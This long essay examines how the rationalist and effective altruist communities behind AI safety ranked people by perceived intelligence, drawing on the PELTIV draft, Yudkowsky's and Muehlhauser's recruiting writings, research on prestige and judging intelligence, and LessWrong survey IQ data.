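# Intelligence and status in the rationalist and effective altruist culture of AI safety

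## The communities, the claims and the measures of intelligence

Much of the field of AI safety grew out of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping groups that formed largely online from the late 2000s. Many of their members study, fund or argue about the risk that advanced AI systems will do great harm. Much of this work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Both members and critics say that people in these groups tend to rank others by how intelligent they seem and to prize theoretical insight. Many members also believed that if anyone solved the alignment problem, it would be a few exceptional thinkers.

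*How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) describes a leaked 2019 draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body. Some of its leaders were testing a metric called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), with which staff would score people who came to the movement's conferences. The dimensions included integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, agreement with the movement's values, and IQ. People earned points for IQ only if they scored above 120, and someone with the population average of 100 lost points. The draft listed real people as test cases and equated 13 PELTIV points with 3 million "aligned dollars".

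Cremer, a researcher who had become a critic of the movement, says the document was clearly a draft, and its instigator told her that the measure was dropped. The document is therefore evidence only of what a few staff thought worth trying. Charities commonly score supporters by how much they might give, but an IQ entry is much stranger. Conference staff do not test attendees, so the number would presumably have been a guess.

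One commenter on *High status eschews quantification of performance*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, has experience of building up the community and uses scores on the SAT (the American college admissions test) and places at top universities as stand-ins for IQ when deciding "who to respect, listen to and invest in". The commenter adds that intelligence is rarely the main doubt about a person, and that reliability and ethics are harder to judge.

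### Where the communities came from

The rationalist community formed in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about errors of reasoning and now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Han's *Rat Traps*, a critical history of rationalist writing, follows the community from there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, started LessWrong in 2009, and within a few years its top writers, including Scott Alexander, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, had started their own blogs. Alexander's was Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Most of these blogs had no institutional backing, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. Readers could not judge writers by degrees or job titles, which may partly explain why the intelligence a writer showed in an essay came to matter so much.

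Yudkowsky was already working on AI, having co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was the first organisation devoted to the alignment problem, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In his early essays, which brought many readers to the problem, he also wrote a good deal about who was fit to work on it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* traces it to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which looked for the best ways to help people alive today. Work on animal welfare followed, with Animal Charity Evaluators in 2012. A growing part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and this view led easily to concern about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

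By the 2010s people and money were moving freely between the two groups. Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong, then ran MIRI, and in 2015 moved to Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Cremer recounts that Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for academic centres such as the Future of Humanity Institute, for think tanks and for journalism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes millions going into Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and a similar fund at Longview Philanthropy. The Future Fund ended when his exchange collapsed that November. Han also finds in the rationalist blogs early traces of the group that later founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers.

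These communities were small. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* cites a series of surveys from 2019 that put the number of engaged effective altruists at 2,315 and of active ones at 6,500. Among so few people, a reputation for brilliance can spread by word of mouth.

### Prestige and dominance

A status norm is a shared, mostly unwritten rule about which qualities earn a person respect and deference. These rules change over time. According to Cremer, early effective altruists competed over how many mosquito nets they had paid for, while later ones competed over how many machine learning papers they had co-authored at big AI labs.

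Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish two routes to status. Henrich and Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), define dominance as status based on force or the threat of it, and prestige as deference that others give freely. They argue that prestige arises because learners do well to copy the most successful person around and copy better up close, so they flatter and defer to that person in exchange for access. Once many people do this, newcomers who cannot yet tell who is good can start by copying the people others defer to.

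The rationalists knew this theory. *Social Status*, an essay on the blog Melting Asphalt, explains that people avoid dominant people and seek out prestigious ones. It adds that dominant people take their perks, while prestigious people receive theirs from admirers.

How well freely given deference tracks skill depends on how much people can see of one another's results. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* reports an experiment that varied how much participants could see. Prestige was a reliable sign of skill in every condition except the one with the poorest information about results, where the link was much weaker and several participants with little skill gained considerable prestige. Alignment theory in its first decade seems to have been closer to that condition, since nobody had an advanced AI system on which to test a proposal. The comparison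 is loose, but it gives a reason to doubt that the most admired people were always doing the best work.

Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied 30 existing groups of five in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and chess clubs. Members answered 40 general knowledge questions alone and then together, voted for one person to play a bonus round for a £500 prize, and rated each other. Prestige and dominance ratings were both associated with perceived influence on the group's answers, but not with how much the person knew. Yet the votes for the bonus round went to the members with the highest individual scores, which nobody in the group had seen. People could tell who knew the answers when money depended on it, but they gave their general respect on other grounds. A trivia quiz is very different from research,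 and the groups may have had good reasons to respect members for things other than general knowledge.

In AI safety, status based on admiration mixes with status based on dominance. Brand and Mesoudi count withholding resources as a form of dominance, and a senior figure who is admired for insight may also decide who gets a grant. Deference to such a person is not entirely voluntary, even when the admiration is real. One of the people who wrote to Cremer complained that anyone who disagreed with "the power holders" was wasting their time.

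### What IQ measures

An IQ score summarises performance on a battery of mental tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Test makers scale it so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15. Scores follow a normal distribution closely enough that any score converts into a percentile, the share of people who score lower:

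| IQ | SDs above the mean | Percentile | Roughly one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84 | 6 |
| 120 | 1.33 | 91 | 11 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.9 | 740 |

The PELTIV draft's threshold of 120 would have awarded points for IQ to about one person in eleven in the general population. Very high IQ scores are less reliable, because few people score that high and tests contain few questions hard enough to separate them. For this reason, the LessWrong commenter who sorts people by SAT scores puts less weight on IQ differences above about 135.

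People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general cognitive ability, or *g*. An IQ score estimates *g*, with some error and some influence from the particular tests used. Researchers disagree about whether *g* is a single thing in the brain or a statistical summary of many abilities, but most of the evidence on achievement doesn't depend on the answer.

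Range restriction causes more confusion than anything else in this subject. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.5 with some measure of research success across the whole population, and an institute then admits only people with IQs above 130. Within the institute the SD of IQ shrinks from 15 points to about 5, a ratio *u* of 0.34. If the underlying relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation *r* among the admitted follows from the correlation *ρ* in the population:

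*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

With these numbers *r* comes to about 0.19. IQ would explain under 4% of the variation in success among the institute's members, against 25% outside, although each extra IQ point would still predict exactly the same gain in success. So a weak correlation among professional researchers does not show that intelligence is unimportant for becoming one. It does mean that IQ is a poor guide to which of them will do best, which is what a grantmaker choosing among strong applicants has to judge.

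### Judging intelligence from talk

People in these debates use "intelligence" to mean three different things. Measured intelligence is a score from a test taken under controlled conditions. Self-reported intelligence is a score people report from memory or their own estimate of their ability. Perceived intelligence is how intelligent other people judge someone to be. A community that gives no tests can base status only on perceived intelligence.

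Test scores, self-estimates and acquaintances' ratings of intelligence agree less than one might expect. Among students, correlations between self-estimates and test scores rarely exceed 0.30, according to a review that *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence* cites. The correlations are somewhat higher in the general population, as one would expect, since ability varies more there than among students. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a study in which test scores correlated at 0.32 with people's ratings of themselves and at 0.29 with ratings by people who knew them. At a correlation of 0.30, ratings put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

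Strangers have less information, and their accuracy depends heavily on what it is. They judge intelligence poorly from faces alone. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, the average rater's guesses correlated at 0.13 with the targets' scores on a reasoning test, and some raters did worse than chance. Attractive faces also tend to seem more intelligent. *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* found a correlation of 0.76 between how intelligent and how attractive 80 faces seemed.

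Talk reveals more about a person's intelligence. Borkenau and colleagues, in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, filmed 600 people in 15 short episodes each and found that impressions from the films strongly predicted test scores. In *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University rated one another after five-minute meetings and then took three tests. That paper's subtitle calls such first impressions "probably wrong". The difference in findings may be partly due to the amount of evidence, since fifteen filmed episodes show far more of a person than one short chat does.

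Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, reports an experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues in which 198 people watched one-minute videos of 50 others doing tasks such as reading a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry". More intelligent viewers judged the speakers' intelligence somewhat more accurately, as did viewers who were good at reading emotions. The accurate judges relied on how clearly the person articulated and on the content and vocabulary of the speech. But no trait of the viewers correlated with accuracy at more than 0.23, according to *The good judge of intelligence*, a summary of the same experiment. A group of intelligent people should therefore not put much trust in its members' impressions of who is intelligent. The cues they rely on also probably favour confident speakers over people who are nervous or working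 in a second language.

None of these experiments asked judges to rank people who were all highly able, which is the usual task at an AI safety workshop. Judges would probably be less accurate there, because correlations shrink when the range of ability is narrower (range restriction). On the same assumptions as before, if a judge's impressions correlate at 0.30 with IQ in the general population, the correlation would be about 0.11 among people who all score above 130.

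Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that people at the top of a community resist clear measures of performance because the results can lower their position but not raise it. The LessWrong post that drew the comment about SAT scores discusses this argument. In several replies, commenters object that people learn to game any measure that carries rewards, so informal judgement may be less bad. Both points seem right, and together they help explain how a community so interested in IQ came to award status mostly by impression.

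### Four claims that need separate evidence

People arguing about intelligence in AI safety tend to conflate four claims, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

The first claim is that the communities rank people by intelligence. This is a claim about behaviour, and the evidence for it comes from founding texts, internal documents, selection criteria and first-hand accounts. The PELTIV draft and the SAT comment are both evidence of this, though neither shows how common the practice was. A high average IQ among members would not show that they do this, since intelligent people can respect each other for other qualities.

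Researchers use long-term studies to find out whether intelligence predicts research achievement. They test young people and count their doctorates, papers and patents decades later. Whether the results hold does not depend on what people on LessWrong believe.

A third claim, that alignment needs a few exceptional people, goes well beyond any such correlation. It depends on whether the problem can be divided among many competent researchers or requires an insight that very few could have. Arguments about the structure of the problem are relevant here, as is the record of who has produced useful alignment research. Data on inequality in scientific output are only indirectly relevant, because a small share of researchers may well produce most of the important work and owe it to persistence, good mentors or luck as much as to intelligence.

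The fourth claim is that the ranking does harm by driving away able people, rewarding the wrong ones or making newcomers miserable. Personal accounts can establish that some people suffered, but showing that the field lost by it requires a comparison with other fields or other ways of choosing people. Experiments on how people respond to a demand for brilliance provide part of that comparison. The harm could be real even if the other three claims are true. Suppose alignment does need people of rare intelligence, and the communities look for them using impressions that correlate with IQ at 0.30. About two-thirds of people with an IQ of 130 would then fall outside the top sixth of the judges' ratings.

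## What the founders wrote about who could do the work

Much of the evidence that these communities ranked people by intelligence comes from what their leaders wrote while recruiting. Between about 2000 and 2012, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute published job descriptions, essays and plans that described the kind of mind the work required. Readers argued back in the comments, and several of their objections still look sound.

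### The seed AI programmer

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design and then use its greater ability to improve it again. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, relied on open-source development, in which any volunteer can contribute code. Around 2000 he dropped that approach in favour of a private research team. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. Needing only a few people would also allow him to be much more selective about whom he recruited.

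Yudkowsky described the people he wanted in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a web page from 2002 or 2003. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruist movement, quotes part of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. Yudkowsky was looking for "the best True Hackers we can find" and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". He admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away. He added that the people he ended up hiring would not have needed to read it all, since for them "a hint was enough to fill in the rest of the pattern".

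On LessWrong, readers later described the page. One recalled several pages explaining that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by a statement that the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary business programming language. Another understood it to mean that people who were not geniuses could donate or compete for a limited number of lesser programming jobs. A third always thought of Reid Barton, the first person to win four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but guessed that Yudkowsky had meant to set the bar lower.

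Yudkowsky may have had good reason to discourage people. One reader supposed that he was constantly meeting people who thought the problem was easy. But he expected the right candidates to recognise themselves, and confident people do that more readily than able people who doubt themselves, so a warning like this probably puts off the wrong people.

### Three essays from September 2008

Yudkowsky set out a more general picture of talent in three essays on consecutive days in September 2008. The first, *The Level Above Mine*, opens with a friend who had borrowed a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and said that Jaynes was like "a thousand-year-old vampire", because vampires in fantasy stories grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky understood the comparison because Jaynes was the first author whose mathematical arguments had struck him as formidable. He was placing himself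 on the same scale as everyone else, well below the top. A few years later he gave "a sense of inadequacy" as his reason for wanting to study more mathematics.

The next day, in *Competent Elites*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was surprised by "the degree to which the world is stratified by genuine competence". He had expected venture capitalists to be fools in suits. Then he met Steve Jurvetson, who took apart a bad analogy between immune systems and nanotechnology more thoroughly than Yudkowsky had planned to. At a private gathering where about half the guests ran companies, he found people who understood difficult topics faster, made fewer mistakes and seemed "happier and more alive". By contrast, he left a mainstream AI conference early, wondering what he was doing there.

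In the third essay, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky applied the picture to his own field, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do most of the mental work that people do. At one of the first AGI conferences, he had lunch with the head of a funded corporate AGI project, who turned out to be a creationist. Most of the others struck him as "ordinary". He placed them a level above the average researcher at a mainstream conference but below famous names such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He thought that people as able as Norvig could see how hard AGI was and made their careers elsewhere, so the field attracted people who could not see this.

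Put together, the essays give a rough ranking:

| Yudkowsky's examples | What he noticed |
|---|---|
| E. T. Jaynes | "Terrifying swift perfection" in his book |
| Steve Jurvetson; the roboticist Rodney Brooks | Jurvetson's level was where people routinely had interesting thoughts that were new to him |
| Partners at lesser venture capital firms; members of Congress; typical AGI researchers | The partners could hold up their end of an interesting conversation but did not sound very original |
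| Ordinary researchers at a mainstream AI conference | Presumably "passable work", but far below the big names |

Yudkowsky drew practical conclusions from this ranking. He tried to tell one eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry that he "didn't have a hope" of working on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are safe for humanity. He also said the ranking was why he did not panic when yet another AGI project promised success within five years. He feared "the mob" rather than individual researchers, because the mob might produce an AI by sharing partial successes and piling up hacks.

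One commenter, James Miller, replied that most innovation comes from gradual improvement, so fifty people just bright enough for a master's in chemistry would be worth far more than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He expected AGI to grow out of small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. Another commenter answered that gradual improvement depends on earlier breakthroughs. Both had a point, but AI's progress has looked much more like large companies improving one system after another than like a small team working from a finished theory. Yudkowsky had allowed for the gradual route and thought it was the dangerous one. He later argued, most fully in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", that safety in particular needs a rare kind of researcher.

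### Why the levels are hard to test from below

Yudkowsky wrote that "you can't discriminate more than one level above your own", and that someone who finds every professor brilliant will not be able to tell a typical AGI researcher from a top name in AI.

If Yudkowsky was right, people well below the level of two others would see no difference between them. But they would also see no difference if none existed, or if he had put the two in the wrong order, so their disagreement could never count against his ranking. Readers who say they can see the levels are also claiming a fairly high level for themselves, which gives them a reason to say so whether or not it is true.

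The idea that it takes ability to recognise ability is partly right. But the more intelligent viewers in the one-minute video experiment had only a modest advantage, and the results don't suggest a threshold below which people cannot recognise differences in ability.

A reader of *Above-Average AI Scientists* asked whether one could grade people by blind-testing their ability to tell the levels apart. In principle, several people who claim the ability could read anonymous transcripts, rank the speakers independently, and then wait to see who did the best work. Agreement among the judges would not be enough. As Robin Hanson pointed out to Yudkowsky at the time, if famous people seem clever to you, you may be using the same cues as the people who made them famous. Another commenter noted that a chief executive's job includes seeming clever and getting others to follow.

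Yudkowsky acknowledged the force of Hanson's point, and his own essay contains evidence for it. He thought Brooks's theory of AI was dreadful and could recall no striking insight from his talk. The two had not spoken for long, yet Brooks came across as "formidable, somehow". Yudkowsky could also easily imagine Jeff Skilling, the disgraced head of Enron, sparkling in conversation. He called his sample of the elite "incredibly cherry-picked". In the comments, he mentioned that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average, so something besides competence must have helped them rise.

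He defended his judgement by saying that he only needed to make broad distinctions, not choose among twenty nearly equal candidates. Some of the evidence was also hard to fake, because a person has to know mathematics to talk well about it. He had also met socially awkward people whom he still rated highly. He would not give up his judgement unless somebody offered a better standard. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that Jaynes was cleverer than most conference speakers, but it gives much less support to telling a particular volunteer that he has no hope.

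Ben Goertzel, who led his own AGI project, doubted that people could be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. He saw intelligence as messy and many-sided, and thought nobody yet knew which kind would lead to AGI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might be giving the highest marks to people who were good at the kind of thinking Yudkowsky himself valued. Goertzel later asked whether "level" meant IQ, scientific accomplishment, or "degree of agreement with your belief system".

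He was teasing, but the essay gave him some grounds. Yudkowsky exempted from his criticism any AGI researcher who spoke "fluent Bayesian", meaning someone comfortable with the probabilistic reasoning he taught and admired. He also asked his critics whether a person could have the knowledge and intelligence to build a mind reliably and still be a creationist. Goertzel strongly agreed that one could. Yudkowsky treated a mistaken view of how natural minds arose as evidence about a person's grasp of minds in general. That inference is fair up to a point, but it made a person's "level" depend partly on holding the right opinions.

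A commenter called Phil objected to giving intelligence so much weight. He proposed a different measure of fitness for the work:

score = intelligence × precision / self-estimated precision

Precision is the share of a person's answers that turn out to be good. People who judge their own reliability correctly keep their full intelligence score. Someone who is right half the time but expects to be right 90% of the time keeps only 56% of it. Others pointed out that the formula also rewards people for underrating themselves. Phil accepted this because he thought overconfidence was a much worse fault in anyone trying to build a superhuman AI. He ranked Yudkowsky below other AGI researchers he knew because he considered him overconfident.

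### The 2009 call for visiting fellows

A year later the institute's recruiting had a very different tone. In December 2009, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited LessWrong readers to join the institute's projects, with room, board and, where necessary, airfare paid. Fifteen people had spent the previous summer in a shared house in Santa Clara, California. Salamon wrote that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had never contacted the institute because they feared they weren't good enough. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. She urged people to apply and let the institute decide, since an extra application took little effort to read and losing a candidate could do great harm.

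Salamon asked for an ability to get things done, a serious wish to become more rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). She listed "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" as one of 14 optional extras, alongside management experience, web design, a legal background and differing from the typical LessWrong reader in some useful way. When an 18-year-old who had left high school asked what to learn, she recommended people skills and the habit of finishing things as well as mathematics or programming.

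The replies to the call suggest she was right about the problem. Several readers had ruled themselves out, and some blamed the old seed AI page. One said it "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". Another had given up on being useful to the institute after reading the page, but had finally applied that day.

Yudkowsky answered that the page was about joining "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that the institute had other work for other people. He agreed that the page needed updating, but added that anyone writing to him rather than to Salamon would get his attention by mentioning the IMO. He said Salamon and some of her colleagues could work with a much wider range of people than he could. The higher of these two standards applied to the work he believed would decide humanity's future, and newcomers could easily see that the people who met it had more prestige.

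Yudkowsky knew from his own life how a reputation for brilliance can discourage others. In the same thread, he described a childhood friend who wanted to be a lawyer. The friend's parents warned that he might not be clever enough because "he's not Eliezer Yudkowsky". Yudkowsky sent word that his friend was plenty smart enough, and the friend became a lawyer. He thought some people around him may have avoided the field that suited them best because he already looked better at it.

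Another reader wondered why the institute recruited from an amateur forum instead of Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. "Not nearly high-end enough," Yudkowsky replied. He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, young superstars of other kinds, and experienced older ones. He wanted as much "diversity of genius" as he could fit into a very small group. Nobody yet had the professional skills he needed, so he looked for "proof of relevant talent and learning rate".

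The reasoning is sound up to a point. When nobody has experience, an employer must look for signs that a person will learn fast. It is less clear that contest results are such a sign. A doctoral student who had competed in the programming olympiad replied that solving small, well-defined problems does not necessarily prepare a person for research. Researchers have to put together a body of work, see analogies between theories and guess which direction will be productive. The student had also met "deeply brilliant superstars" at Google.

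The reader who had asked about Google then wanted to see the institute's mathematics, code or published papers. The institute had little to show. Yudkowsky said that he did not yet know how to write a Friendly AI, that he had mathematics he had not written up for publication, and that a book on rationality came first. He had very little patience with academic journals, whose rules he saw as status games. One commenter sympathised, having received some eighty citations for a cryptographic design posted only to a mailing list and a home page. But the commenter warned that Yudkowsky could not ignore those games so easily, because his plans relied on outside money.

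Without papers, outsiders had to judge the institute's researchers mainly by their essays and conversation. Prestige is least likely to match skill under those conditions. Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky told Wei Dai, another contributor, that Dai was more rational than the vast majority of people he disagreed with, and a reader asked what test had established this.

### The plan for "superhero mathematicians"

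In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then running the institute, published *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He did not think it obvious that the institute should eventually host such a team, but he argued that working towards one would attract valuable people either way. He called the team's prospective members "superhero mathematicians". They had to be highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics; trustworthy, because most of the work could be dangerous if it leaked; altruistic; hard-working; unusually rational; and committed enough to reducing AI risk that no hedge fund could lure them away.

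For mathematics he set the bar at "probably the IMO medal-winning level", since the team would have to create a good deal of new mathematics. The IMO is a yearly contest for secondary school pupils. Muehlhauser suspected that the number of people on Earth who met all six criteria was close to zero, so the institute would have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed to him even more "fixed" than the other qualities, and he therefore proposed to start with it:

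1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

If mathematical ability is fixed and the rest is at least partly trainable, this order saves money, because nobody spends months training a person who can never qualify. But an able person whom the recruiters overlook at the first step never gets the chance to show the other five qualities. Muehlhauser's post offered no evidence that mathematical ability is as fixed as he supposed.

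Commenters argued most about the olympiad standard. A medallist from an international science olympiad thought it far too narrow, because many able people never hear of these contests, have other commitments or procrastinate, while some who win owe it to good teachers or keen parents. The medallist had nearly missed the first round, and two former teammates had gone into medicine "to make money". Fewer than 500 people win IMO medals each year, and few of them would also pass the tests of altruism and commitment. The medallist suggested looking at the top 1% on a college entrance test instead.

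Muehlhauser replied that he had written "level", and that other results could also show that level. Someone at the institute cheerfully admitted that they had been "IMO fetishists" even before meeting Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who had become a research associate there. Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, defended the use of contests more carefully. He wrote that most people at that level have no medal and that some medallists fall short of it. But until research careers begin in earnest, he argued, contests produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign of general intelligence, so he and his colleagues had used them heavily to screen applicants for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. He described himself as a "very marginal" medallist who could easily have missed getting a medal.

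Christiano also suggested why people at the institute spoke of medals instead of saying "top 0.01%". He thought they probably wanted to avoid being precise and to use a measure that reflected well on the current state of affairs. A group's standards of excellence often suit the people already in it, and Christiano deserves credit for saying so about a standard that suited him.

Another commenter proposed original research as a better predictor. The reply was that teenagers rarely have any to show, and that when they do, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided the work, whereas standard tests are available to nearly everyone. A critic pointed out that recruits chosen this young would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. The answer was "Yes. So?", followed by the suggestion that the institute could spend those years interesting them in rationality and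 existential risk, though that would have been a long wait for someone who expected advanced AI within a decade or two.

The same standard was awkward for the institute's own staff. One reader observed that none of the core members seemed to have done anything interesting in mathematics, and thought they talked about elite ability to impress people who could not check it. The objection is harsh, and people can pick good mathematicians without being great ones themselves. But they do need a record of picking well, and the institute did not yet have one.

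A more serious complaint concerned philosophy. Much of the Friendly AI problem at that time was philosophical, including the question of what goals such a system should have. One commenter understood the plan to be a team of mathematicians around a single philosophically minded person like Yudkowsky, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. The commenter argued that the institute should not build the team if it could not find a second such person. Another thought the leaders came close to equating mathematical ability with philosophical ability. A different reader replied that studying more mathematics and science would improve a talented philosopher but would only turn someone without that talent into a mathematician or scientist, and guessed that the institute's staff held a similar view. Muehlhauser thanked the first critic and promised a follow-up that would incorporate the points.

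One reader raised a separate worry about the institute's request to hear from people who had done well in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The reader predicted that many of them would put their result down to luck and stay silent, and advised the institute to collect details from everyone who was interested and do the judging itself. Salamon had said much the same in 2009.

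A commenter on a related post by Muehlhauser accused him of treating intelligence as static and of dismissing a reader too quickly as not being elite talent. The commenter wrote that university professors do not tell students they are too stupid to help with a problem. But Muehlhauser had said that the institute needed many other kinds of help and had given the reader someone to contact. As with the seed AI page, some people took an offer of lesser work as a rejection.

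These documents contain much less evidence of how members treated one another in daily life. Readers gave *Competent Elites* 148 points in LessWrong's voting system, but a vote for an essay does not show that the voter chose friends or colleagues by its ranking of people. Those who were discouraged and left for good would not have been there to comment. The institute could also be much more relaxed in practice than its founder's writing suggested. One participant in the 2009 summer programme was a Swedish software developer with less than a year's experience in the industry, who had worried about being nowhere near talented enough. The developer spent five weeks working on a website and some papers, returned later that year, and mainly regretted having waited so long to get in touch.

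## What community surveys say about members' IQ

The founders were looking for people of rare ability. LessWrong's surveys suggested that the site had attracted many of them, but the average IQ that respondents reported was almost certainly too high. Year after year, those who gave an IQ reported about 138 on average, a score that only about one person in 200 reaches. Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, now puts the true average at around 128, and a later estimate puts it at 122.

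### What respondents reported

In 2009, 166 people took the first survey and reported an average IQ of 146. In 2011, 1,090 people took part and the average fell to 140. From 2012, Alexander also asked for SAT scores, which he thought people were less likely to get wrong.

| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Gave an IQ | Mean IQ | Gave an SAT score out of 1600 | Mean SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
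| 2012 | 1,195 | 382 (32%) | 138.7 | 321 (27%) | 1486 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 506 (31%) | 138.2 | 411 (25%) | 1474 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 472 (31%) | 138.3 | 395 (26%) | 1471 |
| 2023 | 558 | 137 (25%) | 135.4 | 131 (23%) | 1499 |
| 2024 | 279 | 66 (24%) | 137.4 | 73 (26%) | 1493 |

Readers of Alexander's blog reported similar IQs. About 5,500 people took the 2017 Slate Star Codex survey, and *The average rationalist IQ is about 122*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, gives their average IQ as 138.5 and their average SAT score as 1472. *ACX Survey Results 2025* lists 5,975 respondents for the blog's successor, which still attracts far more than LessWrong does. The organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* planned to close it on 8 January 2026 and had set aside five questions for intellect and fifteen for estimating probabilities.

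These are surveys of readers, few of whom work on AI safety. In *2014 Survey Results*, 37% of respondents were students and under 3% gave AI as their field. By 2023 the share in AI had risen to nearly 16%, but that includes people who build AI systems and don't work on safety. The IQ averages are therefore weak evidence about the staff of MIRI or any other research group.

### Why the reports run high

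More than two-thirds of respondents left the IQ question blank, and people with low scores are probably more likely to skip it. In 2011 the reported IQs ran from 110 to 204. If the true average were 125, with a standard deviation of 13, about one reader in eight would score below 110, yet nobody reported such a score. However, a reader who compared SAT and ACT scores (both are American admissions tests) found little difference between people who gave an IQ and those who did not. That comparison leaves out the people who reported no score at all, about a quarter of respondents in 2012.

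In 2023, a quarter of those who gave an IQ had taken the test at 13 or younger. A child's IQ compares the child with others of the same age, so a child who develops early scores high and may lose the lead later. Schools and parents also tend to test children who already seem gifted. To see how much this mattered, Alexander picked out 101 people from the 2013 survey who had taken a reputable test after the age of 15. Their average was 139, so childhood scores do not seem to explain much of the problem.

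People who have taken several tests may report their best result. On a good test, with a reliability of 0.9, chance moves a person's score up or down by about 5 points. Reporting the better of two results therefore adds nearly 3 points on average, and reporting the best of four adds about 5. In one *SSC Survey*, Alexander tried to prevent this by asking for the "most recent" professional test and ruling out Internet tests. He also specified a standard deviation of 15, because some tests use a wider scale, on which the same performance gets a higher score.

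In the 2014 LessWrong survey, about 150 people said their IQ score came from a respected test such as the WAIS, the standard one for adults. Their average was 140, slightly higher than everyone else's, so free online tests, which often inflate scores, cannot be the main problem with LessWrong's IQ figures.

The 378 respondents who took the same free online test in 2012 averaged 126, about 13 points below the self-reports. In *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander trusted this figure least, because it came from "a random Internet IQ test", it agreed poorly with the other measures, and people had complained that the test behaved oddly. His doubts were reasonable, since a reader found that the test correlated at 0.45 with self-reported IQ among people with positive karma (points from other users' votes), but at −0.11 among the rest. Still, most later estimates of the average have been within a few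 points of 126.

Alexander's main defence of the self-reports was that SAT scores confirmed them. Using a conversion table from a popular website, he turned the 2012 average of 1486 into an IQ of 144. But the table was out of date, because the SAT's makers had rescaled the test in the mid-1990s and a given score had been less unusual since then. In the 2013 results, Alexander wrote that the IQ numbers had withstood every challenge and "should be presumed accurate". A reader pointed out the error under those results and put the correct figure for 2012 at about 128. Alexander dropped the old table ten years later, after another writer, Sebastian Jensen, raised the same problem.

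### Checking self-reports against a new test

Alexander gave his revised view in 2024, in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. He used data from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, which had tested people and also asked for their old scores. *What's really true about intelligence and IQ?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) describes the study. The researchers recruited 3,691 people, about half through a platform for paid survey-takers and half through social media. Each person did six or seven tasks drawn at random from 62, which covered skills such as vocabulary, mathematics and logic. The researchers gave more weight to tasks that seemed to measure *g* better, and estimated that the resulting score has a correlation with *g* of between 0.76 and 0.87.

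Converting the scores to IQs required knowing how the general population would have done. Spencer Greenberg, who runs Clearer Thinking, worked this out from education. His participants were somewhat better educated than the average American, so he set their average IQ somewhat above 100.

| Participants | Average IQ on the new test |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 110 |
| Never took the SAT | 110 |
| Took the SAT and forgot the score | 104 |
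| Took the SAT and remembered the score | 116 |
| Reported an IQ from an earlier test | 114 |

The people in the last row had reported an average IQ of 131, which was 17 points more than they scored. Those who reported higher IQs still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.54 between reported and tested IQ.

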